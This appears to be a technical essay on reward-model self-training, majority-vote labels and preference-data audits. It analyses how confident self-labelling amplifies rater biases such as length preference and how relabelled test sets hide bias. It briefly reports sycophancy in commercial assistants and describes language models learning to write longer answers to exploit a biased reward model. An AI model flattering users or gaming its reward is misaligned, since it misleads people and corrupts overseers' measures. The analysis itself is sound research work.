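Across three models and these four datasets, self-training added 7.9 points on average. Sharpening each pair separately can't produce these gains, because a reward model's own label for a pair never contradicts its ranking of that pair. Either training on some pairs corrected the rankings of others through shared parameters, or the extra training helped in some other way. The Stack Overflow row suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right. Training on all the labels there was no better than training on 15% of them, yet self-training still gained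 1.8 points, so the gain probably didn't come from recovering the missing labels. Training a seed model for longer on its original 15% would help to separate the two explanations, but Huang and colleagues compare self-training only with the seed model and the model trained on all labels.

On the three datasets other than Stack Overflow, accuracy rose by an average of 9.7 points, about 4.5 of them in the first round. The second round added the least, and it made Llama-2-13B worse on UltraFeedback. Huang and colleagues think the model had already learned what it could from the easy pairs. Accuracy rose again in the third round, when they switched to the second filter.

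The paper also offers a proof that accuracy never falls from one round to the next, but the UltraFeedback result contradicts it. The proof assumes that the seed model's predictions are right more than half the time, both overall and when it is confident. A model with 70% accuracy whose confident labels are right only 55% of the time meets both conditions, yet training on those labels could easily make it worse. Random errors are unlikely to produce such a model, but a bias could, because a model that overvalues length is most confident when one answer is much longer than the other.

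The accuracy figures would not reveal such a bias, because the test labels come from the same source as the seed labels. Replacing the human seed labels with GPT-4o's made little difference on Anthropic's data, where accuracy after self-training was 68.6% with human labels and 67.6% with GPT-4o's.

### A model that judges its own answers

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, have the model write the answers as well as label them. They first train Mistral-7B by DPO on 2,000 labelled pairs, 3.3% of UltraFeedback. They then run three rounds, with 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 new prompts. In each round, the model writes two answers to every prompt, uses its DPO margin to label one as the winner, and trains on the resulting pairs.

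They also use an extrapolated model to look for doubtful labels. At each word, its logits (the raw scores behind the word probabilities) are

(1 + g) · (current model's logits) − g · (previous model's logits)

where g is 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second and 1/8 in the third. The extrapolated model therefore exaggerates whatever the current round of training has changed.

Extrapolation is close to sharpening. It multiplies the log-ratios that make up a DPO margin by 1 + g, apart from a correction at each word that makes the probabilities sum to one. If the corrections for the two answers cancelled out, the margin would also be multiplied by 1 + g, which is sharpening at T = 1/(1 + g). The temperatures in the three rounds would then be 0.67, 0.8 and 0.89.

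However, Kim and colleagues use the sharpened predictions only to find the 10% of pairs whose labels get the lowest probability, not as targets. They then lower the targets for those labels from 100% to 90%. Exact sharpening multiplies every margin by the same number, which doesn't change their order. It would therefore pick out the same 10% as the current model's own predictions, so any benefit from the extrapolation must come from the word-by-word corrections.

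Softening the labels added little to the improvement from training on the model's own hard labels. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the seed model won 7.7% of comparisons. Three rounds of self-labelling raised this to 19.9% without softening, 19.9% with ordinary softening and 21.1% with the extrapolated model.

Much of it also disappears when the benchmark adjusts for the length of the answers.

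| Model | Raw win rate, before and after | Gain | Length-adjusted win rate, before and after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 7.7% → 21.1% | 13.5 | 9.0% → 15.4% | 6.4 |
| Phi-2 | 5.7% → 9.4% | 3.8 | 7.0% → 9.1% | 2.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.4% → 34.8% | 9.5 | 24.2% → 25.0% | 0.9 |
| Phi-3-14B | 22.1% → 24.1% | 2.0 | 27.7% → 28.8% | 1.1 |

Adjusting for length removes roughly half the gain for three of the models and nine tenths for Llama-3-8B, as one would expect if the models had learned from their own labels to write longer answers. When an external reward model, PairRM, labelled Mistral's answers in a similar procedure, the raw win rate was 9.5% and the adjusted one 11.9%, so repeated rounds of DPO don't produce this pattern by themselves. The seed labels may have contained a mild preference for length that self-labelling amplified. The DPO margin could also be responsible, since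 it sums a contribution from every word and longer answers have more words. Kim and colleagues' results don't distinguish between these causes, but they come closer than those of the other experiments to showing a bias growing through self-training.

Self-labelling still scores higher than PairRM after adjusting for length, at 15.4% against 11.9%. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because PairRM stays fixed while the language model's answers drift away from the kind PairRM was trained to judge. A model that keeps updating its own judgement avoids this problem, but it has no fixed standard for detecting drift in that judgement.

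### Reward models that write out their reasons

A generative reward model writes a critique of two answers and then picks the better one. Its verdict can differ between attempts, so a developer can run it several times and use the majority verdict.

*GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) combines voting with a confidence filter. The researchers first train a separate model to justify preference labels, using 40,500 pairs with human explanations. This model writes reasons for a million labelled pairs, from which the reward model learns to give both a critique and a verdict. In each of three rounds of self-training, the reward model then judges 750,000 unlabelled pairs from Stack Exchange by majority vote over several attempts. The researchers discard malformed outputs, keep the 500,000 labels with the highest confidence, and have the separate model write reasons for them. They then retrain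 the reward model on all the data so far.

Keeping 500,000 pairs worked better than keeping 300,000 or 700,000. Presumably the smaller set left out too many useful examples and the larger one included too many wrong labels. In a test of different amounts of training data, accuracy rose most up to a total of 1.5 million pairs, then more slowly up to 2.5 million.

The finished 8-billion-parameter GRAM-R² model scored 85.7% on RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models detect subtle errors and ignore style. A generative reward model trained on the same million labels, without reasons or self-training, scored 79.2%. A version that self-trained on verdicts alone scored 80.4%, so self-made labels seem to have added only about a point without written reasons. The comparison is rough because GRAM-R²'s training ends with a further round on the 40,500 human-explained pairs, which the model without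 self-training was not trained on.

A 3-billion-parameter model gained 6.7 points from the same data, about as much as the larger model. The larger model had produced all the self-training labels, so the smaller one was not learning from its own predictions. The gain evidently didn't depend on a model labelling its own training data.

The separate model writes reasons for whichever label it receives, so a wrong label gets a fluent justification too. Wang, Mu and colleagues select the reasons most specific to the pair, which removes boilerplate but not false arguments. In one of their examples, GRAM-R² criticizes an answer for saying that the geometric mean of 8 and −10 is undefined over the real numbers, even though that is the usual textbook position.

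*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning instead of imitation. The model judges each pair eight times, and each verdict counts as +1 if it favors one answer and −1 if it favors the other. The method adds the average of these eight verdicts to the average of the labels it gave the pair on earlier visits, and the sign of the sum becomes the pair's current label. If the sum is zero, the pair gets no label. Each verdict earns a reward of +1 if it matches the label and −1 if it doesn't.

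Once a pair's earlier labels all agree, this rule makes them very hard to overturn, whether they are correct or wrong. Their average is +1 or −1, and the current vote can cancel it only if all eight verdicts go the other way. Even then, the pair gets no label on that visit, and its label can flip only on a later one.

Liang and colleagues report that 80.3% of the labels were correct at the start and 91.5% after 320 training steps. One pass through the data takes about 200 steps, and label accuracy had already reached 87.3% at step 160. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from the improved model labeling pairs for the first time, rather than from corrections to old labels.

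The next table shows average accuracy over five benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 70.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on human labels | 69.8% | 72.5% |
| Majority vote | 69.5% | 71.7% |
| Majority vote with memory | 70.3% | 72.2% |
| Majority vote with memory and critique reward | 71.0% | 73.5% |

With the memory, the model's own labels were about as useful as human ones. Training for the last row also included a small bonus for critiques that resemble the model's other critiques of the same pair. Training on human labels didn't include this bonus, so the last row is not a fair comparison between the two kinds of label.

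The averages also hide losses on some benchmarks. Plain majority voting raised the smaller model from 78.6% to 81.6% on RewardBench but lowered it from 63.3% to 61.8% on a benchmark of human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. It also lowered the larger model from 78.8% to 74.2% on RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness.

Removing the memory from the full method reduced the larger model's average to 70.4%, slightly below the untrained model. Removing the current vote but keeping the memory lowered the average much less, to 72.3%. Under the formula, that version never changes a pair's first label. Fixed labels therefore worked better than labels recomputed from the current model each time a pair came up, although differences of a point or so may be partly due to chance. Rewarding the model's confidence in its own words worked less well than rewarding similar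 critiques. On two benchmarks, the confidence reward cut the smaller model's average from 68.2% to about 65.4%, which Liang and colleagues attribute to overconfident mistakes.

The researchers present the method as needing no human labels, but they used human labels to help choose the training pairs. They removed every pair on which the model agreed with the human label in all eight attempts. Using the labels this way probably made little difference, since reinforcement learning gets almost no training signal from a pair on which all the verdicts agree. A developer without labels could drop every pair with unanimous verdicts, though that would also remove the pairs that the model gets wrong every time.

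The method also reduced position bias, which is a tendency to prefer an answer because it comes first or second. When a verdict counted only if it was right in both orders, the smaller model's average over two benchmarks rose from 59.9% to 65.2%, compared with 61.3% after training on human labels. Position bias is unusual because researchers can detect it without knowing which answer is better, since swapping the answers should never change the winner. Swapping doesn't reveal length bias, because the longer answer is longer in either position.

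### When the most common answer is wrong

Majority-vote training became popular for mathematics before researchers applied it to preferences. A language model answers the same problem several times, the most common answer becomes the label, and reinforcement learning rewards the attempts that match it. This works when the correct answer is the most common one, even if it makes up well under half of the answers. If a model gets a problem right 30% of the time and its mistakes are spread evenly over ten wrong answers, each wrong answer comes up 7% of the time, so the correct answer usually wins the vote.

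If a model's most common answer is wrong, training on its majority vote makes that answer more common. Suppose a reward model picks the better answer in a pair 45% of the time. If it judges the pair eight times, the majority picks the worse answer 48% of the time and the better one 26%, with ties making up the rest. Training on these votes tends to lower the model's 45% accuracy. Once accuracy reaches 40%, the majority picks the worse answer 59% of the time and the better one 17%. As training continues, the model gets the label wrong more often, while its judgments become more consistent.

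Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) observed this on a larger scale in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, where they trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics using majority-vote labels. Performance rose at first and then fell sharply, and the share of correct labels was already declining before the fall. When they used the true answers to exclude problems with wrong labels, performance stayed stable. This is good evidence that the wrong labels caused the collapse, since the remaining labels still came from the model's own votes.

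In a similar test on preference pairs, Liang and colleagues removed the pairs whose labels disagreed with the human ones, and the average barely changed, from 73.5% to 73.3%. Late in training, fewer than a tenth of their labels were wrong and the share was falling, whereas in the mathematics experiments it was rising. A small, shrinking share of wrong labels seems to do little harm. Some of the disagreements may also have been mistakes in the human labels.

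In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) separate three properties of a reward that a model generates for itself: its average error, whether it errs by rewarding wrong answers or by failing to reward right ones, and how closely it follows the model's own predictions. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic, starting with correct rewards and then corrupting them to change each property in turn.

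More error slowed learning and eventually caused collapse. At the same level of error, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than withholding reward from right ones. Rewards that closely followed the model's opinion sped up learning on problems where the majority answer was right and strengthened the mistake where it was wrong. When Tan and colleagues then ran real self-rewarding methods on the same arithmetic problems, the error accumulated during training and shifted towards rewarding wrong answers.

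### Where the extra certainty comes from

Training on one's own predictions doesn't have to sharpen them. Suppose a model gives the first answer in a pair a probability p of being better, and draws a label at random with that probability. The label pushes the margin up by 1 − p with probability p, and down by p with probability 1 − p. The average push is

p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0

so a single small step on such a label leaves the margin unchanged on average. The same holds for the unsharpened soft targets described earlier.

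The sharpening comes from how the methods choose labels. Taking the favoured answer or the majority verdict removes the minority labels that would have offset the favoured ones. Truncated sampling does the same less visibly. Liang and colleagues restrict the model, at each word, to the smallest set of most likely options whose probabilities add up to at least 80%. If the model is about to state a verdict with 85% probability, this rule excludes the other verdict, so the 15% doubt is lost before any vote takes place.

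Repeated passes over the same labels also make a model certain. If a model starts at 60%, draws a label once and then fits it completely, it will end at 100% in 60% of such draws and at 0% in the other 40%. The average across draws is still 60%, but the next round can't restore the model's original uncertainty.

None of these steps adds evidence about which answer is better. Suppose a generative reward model judges 100 pairs. On 70 of them, each attempt has a 70% chance of being right, and on the other 30 it has a 30% chance. A single attempt per pair is right 58% of the time. A majority vote over many attempts is right on nearly all of the first group and wrong on nearly all of the second, so its accuracy is about 70%. Training on the votes can teach the model to reach 70% in one attempt, so it needs fewer attempts to use knowledge it already had. The training also makes the model confidently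 wrong about the other 30 pairs. Accuracy would rise above 70% only if what the model learned from some pairs corrected its judgement of others.

A scoring reward model can't make even the first of these gains, because it returns the same score every time and its ranking already corresponds to the result of the vote. Only models whose verdicts vary between attempts can make the improvement from 58% to 70%. GRAM-R² seems to have little left to gain from voting, since a vote over 16 attempts raises its RM-Bench score only from 85.7% to 86.1%.

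Self-training is also limited to the standard of quality that the model already applies. When Kim and colleagues tried their method with no seed labels, starting from a version of Mistral-7B that already followed instructions, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 10.1% to 11.6%. Such a model has already learned to give generally helpful answers. If the labels should reflect something less obvious, such as one hospital's rules for answering patients, the model has no basis for applying that standard until someone gives it examples. More rounds of self-training would instead make it more confident in the standard it already has.

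### Adding other models or a few true answers

Tan and colleagues try to keep models from reinforcing their own mistakes by training several together. Each model answers every problem, and the reward for an answer depends on the share of each model's attempts that gave it, averaged across the models, so a mistake peculiar to one model has less influence. The models train on different sets of problems, which keeps them from becoming too similar. When the models disagree, the method selects fewer attempts that match the majority. After training, Tan and colleagues merge the models into one.

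The reported result is 6.2% better than the best method in which a model rewards itself, and 3.6% below training on verified answers. Averaging across models removes mistakes that the models don't share, but not a bias that they all learned from the same raters.

Wang, Lu and colleagues supplied true answers for a fifth of the problems. The improvement was largest when they used the true answers to pick the problems on which a correction would change training most. Training still collapsed when they picked problems at random or by how varied the model's answers were.

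The effect of correcting a label can't be calculated before buying the true answer, so the method trains two small classifiers to predict it. They use the model's internal activations, the lengths of its answers and how its votes split. The first classifier estimates whether the majority answer is correct. Problems with the most reliable majority answers keep them as labels, with a weight that depends on this estimate. The second classifier predicts which of the remaining problems would change training most if their true answers were known. The method buys the answers to those problems and drops the others. The bought answers also provide new training data for the classifiers.

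With this 20% budget, the method consistently beat majority voting on mathematics and logic and came much closer to full supervision. It can improve on majority voting both by adding correct labels and by excluding labels it classifies as doubtful from training. The earlier test suggests that the exclusion matters a lot, since leaving out the wrong labels was enough to prevent collapse.

### Two possible answers instead of many

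Some of these results change when a model chooses between two answers instead of solving an open problem. In a mathematics problem, the wrong votes can be split among several answers, so the correct answer can win with less than half of the votes. A preference pair has only one wrong verdict, so the correct one needs more than half. The model that solved a problem with 30% of its votes would pick the wrong answer in a pair with the same share.

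Agreement is also weaker evidence when a model chooses between only two answers. Eight independent guesses at a three-digit number will hardly ever produce the same answer five times, but eight coin tosses split 5–3 or wider 73% of the time. A split of at least 7–1 occurs by chance only 7% of the time, so a much stricter threshold filters out most guesses. It doesn't filter out bias, because a model that prefers long answers can vote 8–0 for the wrong answer on every pair where the longer answer is worse.

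Soft rewards, a proposed safeguard, lose their effect on pairs. Tan and colleagues compare hard rewards, which give 1 to every attempt that matches the majority and 0 to the rest, with soft rewards, which equal the share of attempts that gave the same answer. They prove that when the majority is wrong, soft rewards contain less error if the correct answer is the second most common. With two possible verdicts, the correct one is always second when the majority is wrong. If five of eight verdicts are wrong, hard rewards are off by 1 on every attempt and soft rewards by 0.625.

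But GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm in most of these experiments, subtracts the average reward of the eight attempts from each reward and divides by the rewards' standard deviation. With the 5–3 split, the five majority verdicts end up at +0.77 and the three minority verdicts at −1.29 whether the rewards were hard or soft, because any reward that takes two values, with the higher one for the majority, gives the same result. Soft rewards therefore don't protect a pair under this algorithm, though they do change the result on an open problem with three or more different answers.

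The same calculation affects which true labels are worth buying. If the majority verdict on a pair is wrong, the true label reverses the sign of every number, so the five wrong verdicts get −0.77 and the three right ones get +1.29. Every wrong label with a split vote is therefore equally worth correcting by the measure that Wang, Lu and colleagues use to choose problems. A developer buying labels for pairs only needs to predict which majority verdicts are wrong.

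The exception is a unanimous vote. If all eight verdicts are wrong, they all receive the same reward under either label, so every number is zero after the subtraction and the true label has no effect. A scoring reward model trained with the usual cross-entropy loss doesn't have this problem. If it gives the better answer a probability of 5%, a true label pushes the margin by 0.95, close to the maximum, so the model's confident mistakes are the most valuable ones to correct.

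The filters that Huang and colleagues and Wang, Mu and colleagues use keep the most confident labels, so they let those mistakes into the training data. A developer could estimate the error rate by having trusted judges check a random sample of the kept pairs. If 20 of 100 labels are wrong, the error rate is about 20%, give or take 8 points. Checking only pairs with predictions near 50% would not measure the error rate among the labels that the model trains on.

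Purchased labels are also less reliable for preferences than for mathematics. The sum of two numbers doesn't depend on who checks it, but a purchased preference label can have the same rater bias as the seed labels.

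## What audits of real preference data show

Nobody knows the clean labels in a real dataset, so researchers estimate error rates indirectly, by looking for labels to which a model assigns low probability and for disagreement between raters. These methods can detect random flips, but not a bias that most raters share.

### Labels that a classifier finds implausible

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* gives estimates for five public datasets.

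| Dataset | Source of the labels | Labels examined | Labels flagged | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.1% |
| Anthropic's comparisons | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 39.0% |
| SHP (Reddit) | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.8% |

The flags come from Cleanlab, an open-source tool based on a method by Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang. A classifier predicts a class for every example, and the tool flags labels that clearly conflict with the prediction. For example, if the classifier gives answers labelled "good" an average probability of 70% of being good, an answer labelled "bad" is suspect when its own probability of being good is at least 70%. The method assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class. The optimal-transport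 paper rejects this assumption for preference data, because complex or ambiguous prompts attract more errors, yet it relies on Cleanlab for its estimates. It reports no human check of the flagged labels.

The gap between the top three rows and the bottom two may have more to do with the format of the labels than with their quality. The paper classifies single answers as good or bad. HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF contain ratings of single answers, which the researchers split into high and low to get these labels. Anthropic's raters chose between two answers. The dataset has about 161,000 pairs, and 321,600 is almost exactly twice that, so the paper probably counted each chosen answer as good and each rejected one as bad. If both answers to a prompt are good, the rejected one would then look mislabelled even though the rater chose correctly.

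A low rate of flagged labels can also be misleading. GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's ratings, and a classifier can learn one model's rating patterns more easily than those of a crowd. If GPT-4 consistently overrated long answers, the classifier would learn the same bias and flag few of those labels.

The paper's own correction, SelectiveRM, drops labels that don't fit their surroundings. For every label i and every prediction j in a batch, it calculates the cost of matching them:

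cost = (distance between the two answers' embeddings)² + loss between label i and prediction j

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. A match gets a low penalty when the two answers have similar embeddings and the label agrees with the prediction. The method matches a fixed share of the labels, equal to one minus Cleanlab's estimated error rate, in the way that minimizes the total penalty. The unmatched labels have no influence on that training step.

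Dropping the labels that disagree most with the model's predictions works well against isolated mistakes, but it can remove correct labels when many raters make the same mistake. Suppose ten similar long answers all contain an easy-to-miss factual error. Hurried raters label eight of them good, two careful raters label the other two bad, and the model predicts "good" for all ten. If the method keeps 80% of these labels, it drops the two correct ones.

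The paper tested SelectiveRM on the three datasets with low estimated error rates, treating their labels as reliable and flipping some of them. With 20% of labels flipped, SelectiveRM lowered the mean squared error on unaltered test labels from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best competing method did almost as well, at 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062. On HelpSteer, dropping labels without comparing embeddings lowered the error to 0.065, and comparing embeddings without dropping labels lowered it to 0.067.

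The tests left out Anthropic's comparisons and SHP, the two datasets that seemed to need correction most. The paper also acknowledges that the method could fail if the errors resemble the regular patterns in clean labels. This caveat refers to adversarial attacks, but it applies equally to raters' shared preference for longer responses.

### How often raters agree

Wang and colleagues cite agreement rates from the companies that collected the labels. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on about 63% of comparisons, and OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other on 72.6% (± 1.5 points).

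It is tempting to turn these into error rates. If two raters each make a mistake with probability e, independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

OpenAI's 72.6% agreement rate then implies an error rate of about 16%. Anthropic's 63% implies about 25% if the researchers and crowdworkers were equally reliable, or 37% for the crowdworkers if the researchers were always right.

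The formula gives the same result if e is replaced with 1 − e, so raters who are wrong 84% of the time also agree on 72.6% of pairs. If something misled OpenAI's labellers on 30% of pairs, so that they chose the worse answer 84% of the time there and 16% of the time elsewhere, their overall error rate would be 37%, but they would still agree on 72.6% of pairs. Agreement measures how consistent raters are with each other, so it would be 100% if every rater always picked the longer answer, whatever share of the labels was wrong.

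Low agreement doesn't prove errors either. When the mistake in the pasta pair is fixed, 60% of people prefer the short answer as a matter of taste. Two raters would then agree only 52% of the time, though neither would be wrong.

Agreement also depends on which answers people compare. When Wang and colleagues had people judge the outputs of their finished models, the judges agreed with each other 93% of the time, far more often than the raters in either company's data. The judges may have been more careful, but the differences between the answers may also have been easier to see.

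### Preferences that raters share

The best-documented shared bias is towards answers that agree with the user. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, Sharma and colleagues analysed existing human preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy in several commercial assistants.

An association between raters' choices and a feature such as length does not show how many labels are wrong. Suppose raters choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs. If the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs, the raters may have no bias. If it is better in only half, at least 10% of the labels must be wrong. The same problem arises when raters favor answers that agree with the user, since users are often right. Only an independent judgement of which answer is better can distinguish bias from accurate rating.

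If stressful working conditions shift what raters reward, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest, the probability that a reward model learns is an average over the states its raters were in:

average preference = Σ (share of labels given in state s) × (preference in state s)

Changes in a rater's state add noise around a stable preference, and more labels can average this noise out. But if one state is common throughout data collection, it biases the average.

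The paper does not measure how much raters' states have changed any preference dataset. This part of it is argument and mathematics, and the paper also defines its terms, makes five testable predictions, and plans an audit and a pilot study. The public evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from people who moderate content or label harmful material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say there is less evidence about people who rank ordinary answers. The two groups could be connected if workers move between tasks or if the answers they rank are distressing.

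Public datasets are poorly suited to testing the idea. They often include timestamps, but they identify raters less consistently and usually lack records of workload, breaks and earlier tasks. The paper also notes that nobody has yet shown a reliable way to measure the emotional validation it proposes to look for in models' answers. The effect is plausible, but its size is still unknown.

### Disagreements that follow values

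Other differences between raters are more stable. Among the studies that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review, one found that people's beliefs and identities affected which texts they labelled toxic. Another found that language datasets align disproportionately with the views of people who are Western, white, young and college-educated. If those people supply most of the labels, a reward model can learn their values as though everyone shared them.

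Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, build these differences into the model. They group labels by the values behind them in one of three ways: by clustering the reasons that raters wrote, by using an established list of human values, or by using facts about the raters such as age and ethnicity. The model then learns separate adjustments for each group. For preference pairs, it predicts

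p = σ(d / u)

where the margin d depends on the value group, and u is a temperature that the model learns for each group. This is the sharpening formula with u in the place of T, but here the human labels determine the temperature, which can be above or below 1.

Predictions should match observed rates within every group. Suppose half the raters value brevity and choose the short answer 80% of the time, while the other half value thoroughness and choose it 40% of the time. A prediction of 60% is right for the raters as a whole but off by 20 points for each half. Sharpening at T = 0.5 raises it to 69%, closer to the first group's rate and further from the second's.

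Parappan and Henao report better predictions and better calibration within groups than earlier methods on several subjective tasks. This supports the idea that disagreement follows values, since knowing the group wouldn't help if the groups judged alike. When the groups come from written reasons, though, the model is told which group the reason for each test label belongs to. Someone who writes that an act breaks a duty has probably opposed it, so the reason can reveal the label, and this may explain part of the improvement.

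The evidence from Anthropic's comparisons is also indirect. An earlier project attached the values to the preference pairs. Researchers can use them to show that people judge questions about safety differently from questions about helpfulness. To show that people with different values disagree about the same pair, they would need several labels per pair and some information about each rater.

### Letting a reward model correct its own dataset

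Wang and colleagues used their ten reward models to identify labels in Anthropic's comparisons that looked wrong, and tried reversing them. For about 25% of the training pairs, the models' average margin favoured the rejected answer, even though all ten had trained on the opposite label. This is similar to the 22.9% disagreement Cho and colleagues found between a reward model and unaltered labels.

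In one example, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The rater apparently preferred "That's a tough one" to a full paragraph of sensible advice. The average margin was −5.86, so the models gave the rater's choice a 0.3% chance of being preferred. The models were probably right, but a model that simply favored long answers would also have scored the advice higher.

To check the ensemble against another judge, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the validation pairs. GPT-4's labels matched the originals on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest margins, 54.4% of those with margins near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. If GPT-4's labels are taken as correct, reversing the lowest 500 labels would correct about 418 of them and make 82 correct ones wrong. This is a strong result for an ensemble trained only on the original labels, but GPT-4 is an imperfect check because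 AI judges are known to favour long answers.

The researchers then trained new reward models on separate tenths of the data. The models trained on the two tenths with the lowest margins did worse than chance on held-out labels. Reversing the labels in those tenths improved accuracy substantially, so the researchers concluded that the labels had been wrong but still contained useful information.

But a bias shared by the raters could produce the same result. Suppose raters usually choose the longer answer. The lowest-margin pairs would then be those in which someone chose the shorter one. A model trained only on these pairs would learn to prefer short answers and do badly on held-out labels from the same raters. Reversing the labels would teach it to prefer long answers and raise its accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that the reversed labels fit the rest of the dataset better, not that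 they are correct.

The choice of test labels also changed which method looked best. On the original validation labels, the uncorrected models did best, peaking at about 4,500 training steps and then declining. On GPT-4's labels, and on the pairs where GPT-4 and the original raters agreed, the uncorrected models' accuracy fluctuated, while the corrected models were more stable and better overall. Wang and colleagues took this to mean that the uncorrected models had fitted errors in the original labels. This is plausible, but most of the difference between the methods came from ambiguous pairs and pairs with suspect labels, where it is least clear whose label to trust. Testing only on pairs where GPT-4 and the raters agree doesn't resolve this, because it excludes the disputed pairs and keeps any errors they share.

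### When the corrected labels become the test

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) evaluated their method against corrected labels. The method is meant to save human work. GPT-4o labels all the pairs, a reward model trains on those labels, and people then relabel pairs on which the reward model and GPT-4o seem to conflict. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times, and the AI labels that look most reliable.

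Before the experiments, the researchers trained a reward model on the original human labels and reversed every label it disagreed with. This changed 25% of the labels in Anthropic's data and 20% in a set of Reddit summaries. They treated the resulting labels as the ground truth in all their experiments, so a "human" label in their results may be the opposite of what the human rater chose.

With 6% of these labels, accuracy on Anthropic's data rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. A reward model trained on the fully relabelled dataset reached 91.8%. Both figures are well above the 63% of comparisons on which Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed, but reversing the labels had made the task easier by removing the choices that a reward model couldn't predict. If the test set has the same 25% of reversed labels, and the second model's errors are equally common among reversed and unreversed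 pairs, that model agrees with the raters' original choices only about 71% of the time. Huang and colleagues' reward model reached 70.5% on Anthropic's helpfulness data after ordinary training.

Relabelling can hide a bias. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 test pairs, the longer answer is better in 600 and the shorter one is better in 400. Raters label the 600 correctly, but a preference for length leads them to choose the longer answer in 250 of the other 400. They correctly choose the shorter answer in the remaining 150. A reward model learns to prefer the longer answer every time, and the researchers reverse the 150 labels that contradict it.

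| Model being tested | Accuracy on original labels | Accuracy on relabelled test | Accuracy on clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefers the longer answer | 85% | 100% | 60% |
| Always prefers the better answer | 75% | 60% | 100% |

The biased model already scores higher than the accurate one on the original test. Relabelling the test with the biased model's predictions makes its score perfect, lowers the accurate model's score, and raises the share of wrong labels from 25% to 40%. A test set relabelled by a model can't reveal that model's bias, because relabelling removes the labels that contradict its predictions.

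Xu and colleagues justified reversing labels by pointing out that the original datasets contain many mistakes, which would unfairly penalise a method that directs human attention to doubtful pairs. They also ran a non-circular check, training one language model by DPO on the original labels and another on the reversed ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared each model's answers with those of a common starting model on about 4,000 prompts. On Anthropic's data, the win rate was 51.0% with the original labels and 55.7% with the reversed ones. On the summaries, it was 59.4% and 60.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. The judge's instructions asked for concise answers, so a preference for length probably doesn't explain the gain on Anthropic's data.

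That is reasonable evidence that the reversals did more good than harm there, but it doesn't show which correct labels they made wrong. If 18 of every 25 reversals were right, the dataset would improve on average. But if the 7 wrong ones changed labels from the few raters who noticed factual mistakes, the model would lose much of its evidence that factual mistakes matter.

In another experiment, they tested self-training by running the method with no human labels. They started from GPT-4o mini's labels, and each reward model learned only from labels that earlier models had selected or corrected. Over five rounds, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 75.7% on Anthropic's data and from 74.7% to 75.2% on the summaries. With human labels, it reached 87.7% and 83.7%. Even if the ground truth is open to dispute, GPT-4o mini judged by a different standard, and self-training barely moved the model towards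 the ground truth.

### An audit by feature

Before sharpening, a developer can check for rater bias with a few hundred trusted labels. The audit compares the error rate on pairs where a suspect feature favours the better answer with the rate on pairs where it favours the worse one.

1. Choose the features to test before looking at any results. Length, confident tone and agreement with the user are obvious candidates.
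2. For each feature, draw pairs at random from those in which the two answers clearly differ on it. Don't select pairs by the reward model's confidence.
3. Have trusted judges decide which answer is better without seeing the original label or the model's scores. Use tests, proofs or reference works where possible, and let the judges mark a pair as a matter of taste.
4. Keep drawing until there are about 200 pairs in which the better answer has more of the feature and 200 in which it has less.
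5. Measure the error rate of the human labels in each group, then that of the reward model before and after sharpening. Include a model refitted on unsharpened predictions as a control.

These pairs should not be used for training or for choosing the temperature or mixing weight. Otherwise the developer may pick whichever setting happens to do well on them.

The following results are invented, for a dataset in which the longer answer is better in 70% of pairs.

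| Source of the judgement | Errors when the better answer is longer | Errors when the better answer is shorter | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 10% | 40% | 19.0% |
| Reward model, first fit | 6% | 44% | 17.4% |
| Reward model, after sharpening | 1% | 50% | 15.7% |

The overall error rate, in the last column, falls at every step, so a developer who looked only at that column would continue training. The middle columns show that the reward model is becoming more accurate when the longer answer is better and less accurate when it isn't. A language model trained against this reward model would have a growing incentive to write long answers, so its answers would shift towards the kind that the reward model scores less accurately.

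If label errors were only random flips, raters would have similar error rates on pairs where the longer answer is better and pairs where the shorter answer is better. A difference suggests bias, though one group could also be harder to judge. Pairs of roughly equal length provide a baseline. Suppose raters make errors on 20% of those. Error rates of 10% when the longer answer is better and 40% when the shorter one is would then fit a preference for length, which lowers the first rate and raises the second. Rates of 20% and 40% would fit better with some difficulty specific to the second group, such as mistakes hidden deep in long answers.

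Two hundred pairs per group give a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points for an error rate near 50%. The comparison before and after sharpening is more precise because it uses the same pairs. An increase from 44% to 50% means 12 more errors. Chance is an unlikely explanation if 16 rankings went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right, but quite a likely one if those counts were 56 and 44.

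A refit that only rescales the margins would not change the table, so the audit should also record the average loss on the trusted labels in each group.

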